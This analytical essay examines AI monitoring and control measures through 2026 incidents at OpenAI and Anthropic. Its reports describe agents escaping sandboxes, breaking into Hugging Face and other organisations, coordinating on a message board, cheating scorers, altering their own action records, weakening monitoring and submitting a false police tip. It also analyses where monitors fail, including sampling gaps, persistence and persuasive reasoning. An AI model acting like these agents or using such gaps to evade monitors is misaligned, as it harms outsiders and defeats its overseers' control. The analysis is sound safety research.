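Anthropic took that approach with some everyday faults. In early internal use, Mythos Preview used destructive workarounds and took actions that went beyond the task, so Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so a model gains nothing by overstepping secretly. Anthropic can therefore discourage overeager actions without also encouraging hidden ones.

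### Would an ordinary buyer pay for this?

A customer who only wants fewer errors has some reason to care about these restraints. A program that just prints the expected answers is defective, whatever the model wrote while making it. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects real cheating, Google's penalty would have left that customer with more bad code and fewer clues about what was wrong with it.

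However, the customer would have to check the finished work to find this out, and a supplier's chart of admitted shortcuts would give the opposite impression. A short trial might also mislead the customer. In OpenAI's 2025 research, light training against a chain-of-thought monitor made agents more capable and better behaved, and heavier training led to the concealment. A customer who compared two models at that early stage could reasonably prefer the one whose developer had ignored the rule.

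The restraints take so little work that a developer might adopt them anyway. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have built a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably in a couple of person-weeks. Developers also use readable reasoning to find out why a model failed, and Google counts chain-of-thought monitoring among its most effective techniques. The month-long freeze was a bigger sacrifice, but Anthropic was also fixing broken tasks and reward hacks, which customers notice.

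Ordinary customer demand helps least with the loss that most worries Redwood Research. If a model stopped mentioning a bad aim in 15 attempts out of a million, its everyday work would look the same, so customers would have no reason to complain or to pay to keep the mentions. Customers also can't inspect the training. Redwood Research, which had been able to question OpenAI's staff about the company's evidence, said it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

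## OpenAI's monitoring before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI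 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The warning signs

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach. The company meant these agents to work separately, but some had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service.

| Date | What staff or their tools noticed | How OpenAI handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp its significance |
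| June 27 | Unusual scanning of the internal network | Security alert: on-call staff traced it to agents on ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | The shared service went down under heavy agent traffic | Service outage |
| July 5 | Signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the service | Security incident: responders took the service offline, closed the route they had found and rebuilt it; tests resumed on July 7 |
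| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security alert: staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two cases on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials.

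Handling the signs as security and service faults probably delayed OpenAI. Its staff had worked out in June, two weeks before the breach, that agents were the cause, but they didn't realize how much that mattered. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the scanning may have looked like a test going slightly beyond its limits. The same scan from an unknown source would probably have worried them more.

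In July the responders closed the hole in the software and told its maker, as a security team normally would. But the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to get out. The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, and agents were back on the public internet less than 47 hours later.

Nobody seems to have connected the evidence. The June responders knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the July incident were not aware of it. OpenAI now says that behaviour like this does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blames a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and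 the road ahead* (2026).

The alert that ended the incident came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### Overeagerness on a large scale

At OpenAI's request, Redwood Research and METR, another independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied what the agents did from July 7 to 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, so they did not need to get them from Hugging Face. They attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect the cheating. They also tried to alter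 the records of their own actions. These efforts gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for the cheating.

The agents were deceptive but not clearly scheming. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, and they wrote openly in their reasoning about fooling the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped over the same worry, then resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part. The attack therefore looks like an extreme case of overeager action.

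The incident is a useful test of the strategy because it falls between the two problems the strategy targets, careless agents and adversarial ones. The agents had an ordinary motive, but they searched for gaps in the defences as an adversary would, and shared the ones they found. A developer that expected only careless agents would have badly underestimated them.

### Where the monitors were running

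Before the incident, OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its most advanced training runs. It considered these the riskiest uses because they could combine capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The ExploitGym tests also used capable models with tools, but OpenAI expected the sandbox to cut them off from sensitive systems and networks. It seems to have relied on that isolation when deciding where monitoring was needed.

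OpenAI also had a good reason to leave some protections off, because the tests measure the most a model can do and filters that block hacking would distort the result. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally not enabled its deployment safeguards for this reason. But a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person would not change the score, so this reason does not explain why OpenAI left such a monitor off too.

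Savings from routine accidents would hardly have paid for monitoring there. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on computing for such tests, and monitoring adds 20%, or $1 million. An agent destroys very little by deleting everything in a disposable sandbox, so suppose accidents spoil 200 runs a year at $500 each. A monitor that prevented them all would save $100,000, leaving the developer $900,000 worse off. Even if monitoring added only 3%, the low end of Apollo Research's figure for its own product, it would cost $150,000, which is still more than it would save.

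Even a developer with no interest in safety also has a reason to look for cheating, because it wants accurate scores. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, so a model that solved all the others and cheated on these could score 100% instead of 78%. But the developer could look for cheating by reading a sample of transcripts afterwards, which costs much less than monitoring every agent closely enough to stop a test in progress.

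The calculation changes once the developer counts rare, large accidents. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident has led to weeks of delayed research and, as Axios reports, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. If a serious escape would cost the invented developer $100 million, and monitoring would always prevent it, spending the missing $900,000 is worthwhile once the yearly chance of an escape reaches 0.9%. At the start of the year, a finance department might have put that chance at zero, as it might for sabotage. After an internal team saw agents reach the internet in May, an estimate of 0.9% would have been far too low. By June, OpenAI had enough evidence to justify monitoring these tests solely to prevent accidents, but it had not drawn that conclusion.

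### Safeguards already in OpenAI's products

After the incident, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards in its products would have caught the agents. One such safeguard is the automatic review in Codex, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this review on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording.

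This is good evidence for the strategy because OpenAI already recommended the review to customers as protection for everyday coding, and the same review recognised an attack by agents that were looking for weaknesses.

OpenAI also reported that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have flagged the tests as unsafe. This is less informative because ExploitGym consists of hacking, so the filters would presumably have flagged the assigned work as well as the escape.

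In a further experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of what it had been. This is a large improvement, but it is less reassuring when a developer runs many agents that can pass on what they find. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to restart the message board. Suppose the product instructions and software reduce the share of runs that go wrong from 10% to 0.1%. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is still 1 – 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

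These safeguards work only if they are switched on. If a monitor covers a share c of the harmful activity and detects a share D of what it covers, it catches c × D overall. OpenAI had worked hard on D, but c was zero on these tests. A firm that installs monitors to prevent accidents will put them where it expects accidents, and it may not expect accidents where its containment is strongest.

### What OpenAI changed

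OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. In August, when it decided that its upcoming Astra model might be capable of critical cyberattacks, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

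OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring's overhead of roughly 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. After an accident large enough to disrupt its own research, the company is therefore paying for the monitoring itself instead of directly charging customers who want fewer accidents.

OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts are a less expensive change that may matter as much. In June the test kept running because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond to an alert and who can halt or restart a test, which should make it less likely that one team will miss what another has discovered.

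By late October the monitoring had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Lightweight detectors first scan a model's internal activity and pass on anything suspicious, with some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds cause for concern, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person. Activity from internal coding agents and the most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewer.

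Like the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode, this keeps costs down by saving the expensive checks for suspicious cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors clear, because it is still finding out whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample is likely to catch misbehaviour that happens often. If the detectors miss the same behaviour in 60 separate pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 – 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If a model misbehaves only once and the detectors miss it, the chance is 5%.

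OpenAI also tries not to teach its models to hide misbehaviour. When a monitor flags an attempt during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. This avoids the pressure to hide that Google applied by accident. OpenAI trains against cheating in other ways, such as using graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

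### The replay and the September escape

To find out what the new system would have done in July, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching an outside website early on July 8, more than three days before the breach, so the 30 minutes seem to be counted from a later escape on July 9.

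The replay tested OpenAI's monitors on a known event. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a miss would have been worrying. The Codex review result is perhaps more telling, since OpenAI did not design that product around the incident. By contrast, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research looked for unknown weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on July 21 and found several.

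The replay also can't test how staff would respond to the alert. OpenAI believes that 30 hours would have been enough for them to step in. In June, staff had two weeks and correctly traced the activity to agents, but they let the test continue. Whether the new rules would have changed that decision depends on how staff behave when stopping a test is expensive and most alerts turn out to be harmless.

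A real escape in September provides better evidence, because this time the monitors had not seen the event before. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this was a single case, similar to the escapes in July, and it does not show how many escapes the monitors missed.

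OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning a second time. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* links the pause to wider problems. Agents had used login details that people had left exposed online, posted unwanted material on other organisations' websites, and in at least 53 cases uploaded ChatGPT users' private images to image-hosting sites. Training runs with internet access can evidently harm outsiders by accident, so accident prevention is a stronger reason for monitoring them than for monitoring isolated tests.

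According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since chosen to train its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This adversarial testing looks for gaps that no past accident has exposed. The company says the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

In October, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work, for reasons OpenAI could not yet explain.

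### Patching failures one at a time

Shortly before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, thezvi criticised how the company had handled another internal model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how that model got around its sandbox to post a result on a public website, although its user had told it to post only in the company's chat system. OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from its failures, trained it to remember instructions better, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

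Thezvi praised the pause and accepted monitoring as one defence among several, but objected that the model still put its task above its instructions. Thezvi argued that a developer can use each failure to find the underlying problem. One that just patches "the marginal issue over and over" is "sitting on a time bomb", because more capable models will find ways out that nobody has thought to block.

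The July incident gives this criticism a good deal of support. OpenAI closed one route, and within two days the agents had found another. Patching the service did nothing about the training, which OpenAI later discovered had encouraged the behaviour. When a tool didn't work, models sometimes got what they needed by breaking into another part of their environment, and they earned a reward for it.

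OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore gives a model limited access under close monitoring, pauses when something goes wrong, and uses the failure to improve both the model and the safeguards. After July it went beyond patching. It traced the agents' behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals, and started changing its training to address each of them. It found some of this by running improved monitors over the records of past training, so monitoring can help a developer find the cause of bad behaviour as well as block it.

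The reply is convincing about what monitoring makes possible, but nobody yet knows whether the new training has removed the cause. The September escape suggests it had not by then, though some of the changes may have been too recent to take effect. In August, thezvi guessed that the misalignment came from heavier reinforcement learning on long tasks. If so, OpenAI may keep recreating the problem, since persistence on long tasks also makes its agents valuable.

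Selling control measures as accident prevention could make this worse, because customers pay to stop the damage and have little reason to ask why the agent keeps attempting break-ins. If a monitor blocks 99 break-ins out of 100, the accident figures look excellent, but the model is still as likely to attempt one. A developer could guard against this by counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones and treating a high total as a fault in the model.

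### Postponing a larger failure

A more radical objection is that safeguards can do harm by working. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not stop her from falling, so whoever gives her chalk makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen.
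2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

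A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by 20% a year as AI improves. If the chance of failure in each year is h, the expected damage from the first failure is

h / (1 – 1.2 × (1 – h)).

When the yearly risk h is 50%, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.25 units. It doubles to 2.5 units if safeguards cut h to 25%.

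The result depends on counting only the first failure. If failures can happen in any year and the damage adds up, the expected total over ten years is about 13 units with h at 50% and 6.5 with h at 25%, so the safeguards halve it. The argument is therefore strongest if the first failure is catastrophic or if people learn enough from it to prevent later ones.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work. Deleted databases and the breach of Hugging Face fall far below that threshold. Preventing such incidents does not by itself postpone a disaster, and it could deprive developers of warnings that do comparatively little harm. It could also encourage developers to give agents more to do. Customers adopted auto mode largely because it let agents work longer without interruption.

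OpenAI's history somewhat supports the worry about lost warnings. OpenAI changed nothing after the June alert and made a quick repair after the July outage. It paused training and extended its monitoring only after agents had broken into another company. If the July repair had held for a few more months, the first serious escape might have involved a more capable model in tests that were still unmonitored.

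One reply is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safeguards depend on fallible people, near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous. Another reply is that some measures limit the damage whenever a failure comes, as a net would for the climber. Restricting access weakens premise 2 in this way, because a model with no route to the internet can do less harm if it misbehaves. Cappelen and colleagues think the same difficulties apply to these measures, and the July sandbox is an example of one that failed.

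For monitors, the most persuasive reply is that a developer can prevent the damage and still get the warning, because a monitor that stops an escape also leaves a record of what the model tried to do. In September OpenAI caught an escape within minutes and then stopped training to strengthen its defences. But it had also just found the damage to outside websites, so the escape alone might not have led it to stop. A developer that wants to learn from near misses has to be willing to stop work over an escape that harmed nobody, and the savings from preventing accidents will rarely justify that.

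## Anthropic's risk reports and the evaluations its monitoring missed

Anthropic, like OpenAI, left its evaluations largely unmonitored. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed this gap and rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low". Mythos Preview was then the company's newest and most capable model, and its staff used it heavily, but only selected customers had access. The document shows how a developer can use monitoring records to support a claim about risk.

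### How the April argument works

Anthropic was concerned that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. The threat model includes even unintended harm if it is a side effect of something the model clearly shouldn't have done. It excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people.

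For this sort of harm to happen, a model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assessed the two separately:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The first factor corresponds to q in the cost example, and the second to 1 – s. Anthropic didn't give a number for either. It considered six routes to serious harm and rated each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate.

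| Route to serious harm | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring | Best other reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly, many times over | Moderate | Weak | Staff check its work anyway (moderate) |
| A few well-chosen acts against safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Staff check its work anyway (weak) |
| Planting weaknesses in code | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary network security (moderate) |
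| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future (weak) |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Moderate | Weak | Limited damage if it succeeds (moderate) |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to use the copy for harm (moderate) |

The model's apparent lack of any wish to do harm matters at least as much as monitoring on every route to harm. But Anthropic learned about the model's inclinations partly by monitoring its staff's use of it, so a blind spot in the monitors could lead Anthropic to underestimate both the chance that the model would attempt harm and the chance that monitoring would miss it. Because the two are multiplied, if each estimate were a third of the true value, the risk would be nine times the estimate.

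Some of the reassurance comes from precautions against ordinary error. Claude often makes mistakes, so Anthropic's staff check its work before relying on it for any critical part of their research. A model that did safety research badly on purpose would face the same checks. This supports the idea that one measure can guard against both mistakes and sabotage, but Anthropic expects the protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

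Anthropic gave auto mode much less credit. Its most autonomous internal agents ran either in a sandbox or under auto mode's classifier, but the company had tested neither safeguard against the six routes. It thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two safeguards, since the model had already bypassed earlier versions for harmless purposes, but concluded that they would still slightly reduce the chance of a successful attack.

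### Everyday misbehaviour and staged attacks

Anthropic's evidence about what Mythos Preview was inclined to do came largely from ordinary work. The model occasionally ignored its instructions and common sense to get around an obstacle. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 100 in a million completions (single responses from the model), and clear dishonesty in fewer than two in a million.

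These figures include only what the monitors detected. They are probably fairly accurate for open misbehaviour, which the model usually described in its reasoning, but much less accurate for concealment.

Anthropic staged attacks to test whether the monitors would catch deliberate harm. It compared two versions of the monitor that reads both the agent's instructions and its responses. The later version reasons before it decides.

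| What the monitor examined | Earlier version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attacks that staff wrote for an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better on the staged attacks and slightly worse on the real misbehaviour. The drop on real misbehaviour is a single case out of only seven transcripts, so it may be chance.

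Two incidents show more clearly that a system designed to catch sabotage can miss accidents. In both, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. The monitors pass their alerts to a second stage, which discards 95% of them, and researchers read only a few dozen of the remaining cases a week. Anthropic thinks neither incident got through because the second stage prioritizes the six routes. Even when one system detects both accidents and sabotage, reviewers have limited time, so a company has to decide which alerts they see.

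Anthropic tested only parts of its defences against determined adversaries. Three days after publishing the update, it corrected the text to say that its adversarial test of the training monitors had covered only one key component. That component flagged about 90% of a set of known cheats often enough for them to count as a severe problem. METR separately spent three weeks testing the monitors of internal use and found an approach that they almost never caught. Nobody ran attacks written by an adversary through the entire process, from the first alert to a researcher's decision.

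Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors several chances. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p. Exactly one attack is most likely when p = 1/n, and its probability is then

(1 – 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 37% as n grows. Anthropic points out that the remaining 63% covers either no attack or at least two. But 37 points of that are the chance of no attack, leaving only 26 for two or more. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it does so more than once is therefore 26/63, or about 42%. It is lower still for a model that attacks less readily. Repetition helps to expose a model that attacks often, but much less with one that attacks rarely.

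### Six runs out of 141,006

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs, and that in six of these it broke into the real systems of three organisations.

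Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the exercises.

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
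|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
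| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The six runs were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 total, which made them hard to find by sampling. In its August 31 post on alignment and security, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 1% random sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

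A live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and did not publish the package until about the 1,400th. In between, it tried to get an email address, a phone number and the money to pay for one.

The search for past incidents also missed one. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other incidents as serious as these four.

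In its August 31 post, Anthropic listed its work on containing and monitoring internal agents, then wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." Anthropic had already said in its April update that offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so it knew about the gap but had not treated it as urgent. In July it acknowledged that a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. OpenAI had made a similar judgement about its isolated tests.

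Anthropic kept records of most evaluations and could not have found the incidents without them. But it had no reason to search those records until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated the risk as very low for about a year. It called the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not completely negligible in its 2025 pilot report, and the risk from Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible in its February 2026 report. The April rating was also "very low", though higher than for earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the rating to "low" in a report published on August 14.

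The July incidents don't appear to have caused this change, because the August report covered events only up to July 15, eight days before Anthropic began its search. According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Many of those claims depend on the first, that current models are bad at acting covertly.

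The incidents don't directly refute either rating, because no model was trying to tamper with safety research or take any of the other listed routes. But they do weaken a supporting assumption, that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. thezvi objected that Anthropic had missed attacks on real websites until events at OpenAI led it to look, and asked, "are you sure you would notice?" Anthropic's April claim that it would notice covered only its internal use of agents, so the attacks don't strictly contradict the claim, but only because they happened outside that use.

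The January incident makes the problem worse. In April, Anthropic took some comfort from the absence of warning signs in earlier models, including Opus 4.6, but its logs already contained a record of an early version of Opus 4.6 attacking real systems. The attack wasn't evidence of a hidden goal, the main thing Anthropic was looking for, but the absence of warning signs is less reassuring when many of the records are unread.

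### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic then extended its search beyond cybersecurity tests to other evaluations, internal use and training. Its October 9 report describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data protected by a token or a fee, or got around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

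ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* ("'Sent false information to the police': Claude runs riot with 'minor violations'") describes several of these incidents. When a university's public web tool returned an error during a scientific analysis, Mythos Preview found a flaw in another script on the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. A research model that could not open a practice copy of a government form went to the real site and submitted the form there. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it by accident because it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

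The case that drew the most attention also involved Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on July 18 the model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page invited tips about an unsolved murder. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

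The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. An ordinary spam filter, presumably installed to catch spam from people and simple bots, therefore prevented the harm without anyone knowing that an AI model was involved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* says Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

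Earlier in September, Anthropic had published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. That scan may not have included this run, and even if it did, a search for break-ins could easily miss a false statement on a web form. A developer that wants to protect outsiders has to decide in advance which small harms to look for.

Anthropic may soon have less choice about reporting such incidents. According to Ghaffary, the Trump administration said on the day of the October report that it was now requiring AI companies to notify people affected by their models' security incidents. Anthropic suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. The people harmed were outsiders, and the pressure to act came from government and publicity, not from customers who wanted fewer accidents.

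### Neither mistake nor scheming

In July, Anthropic described the cybersecurity incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had told Claude something false. Anthropic changed its mind in its September assessment, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It named two failings in the models. Motivated reasoning, later renamed biased reasoning, is when a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

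The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, about the same rate as before. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before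 the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

These experiments make it hard to call the attack an honest mistake, because an agent that was only misinformed should change course when it gets better information. But the model was not clearly scheming either, since it pursued only the task it had been given and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of what it had done. Somewhat less reassuringly, the model admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the question described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

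Failures like this do not fit an argument that recognises only honest mistakes and scheming. If an agent attacks a real company for hours because it has persuaded itself that the company is part of a game, it is not reassuring that mistakes usually do limited damage or that nobody has caught the developer's models scheming. The April threat model covered such behaviour by including unintended side effects, and Anthropic thought it possible but unlikely that an extreme case could amount to one of the six routes. But much of the supporting evidence was about whether the model had hidden goals and could keep them secret, and a reckless model may have no such goals and hide nothing.

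Honest but biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These would have caught two of the three incidents in its main analysis but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which never sees the agent's reasoning, would also have blocked two of the three, although Anthropic doesn't say which two. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A developer therefore has good reason to use at least one monitor that judges actions without reading the agent's justification for them.

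Persistence also makes a monitor's average detection rate less useful. Suppose a monitor blocks each harmful attempt 83% of the time and the outcomes are independent. An agent that gives up after one block gets through 17% of the time. An agent that tries up to ten routes gets through 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰), even though it isn't trying to defeat the monitor. If the developer stops the agent after three blocks in a row, the figure falls to 43%. What the developer does after a block therefore matters about as much as the monitor's accuracy.

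This partly supports the case for control measures as accident prevention. Customers also suffer when an agent wrongly assumes it is in a test environment, as the one at PocketOS did, so they have a reason to pay for protection. A monitor that can handle persistence and persuasive excuses is better prepared for a scheming model than one built only to catch mistakes, though it would still be untested against an agent that hides what it is doing.

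Anthropic argued in August that a model planning serious harm would think about it so much that the monitors would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts that the planning would stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Staff who see many alerts about agents getting around restrictions to finish their work may get used to them and mistake the first sign of sabotage for more of the same behaviour.

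The latest models behave this way less often, but still do. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

### Alerts that reviewers dismissed

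Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that training tasks which allowed or required cheating contributed to the incidents. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly.

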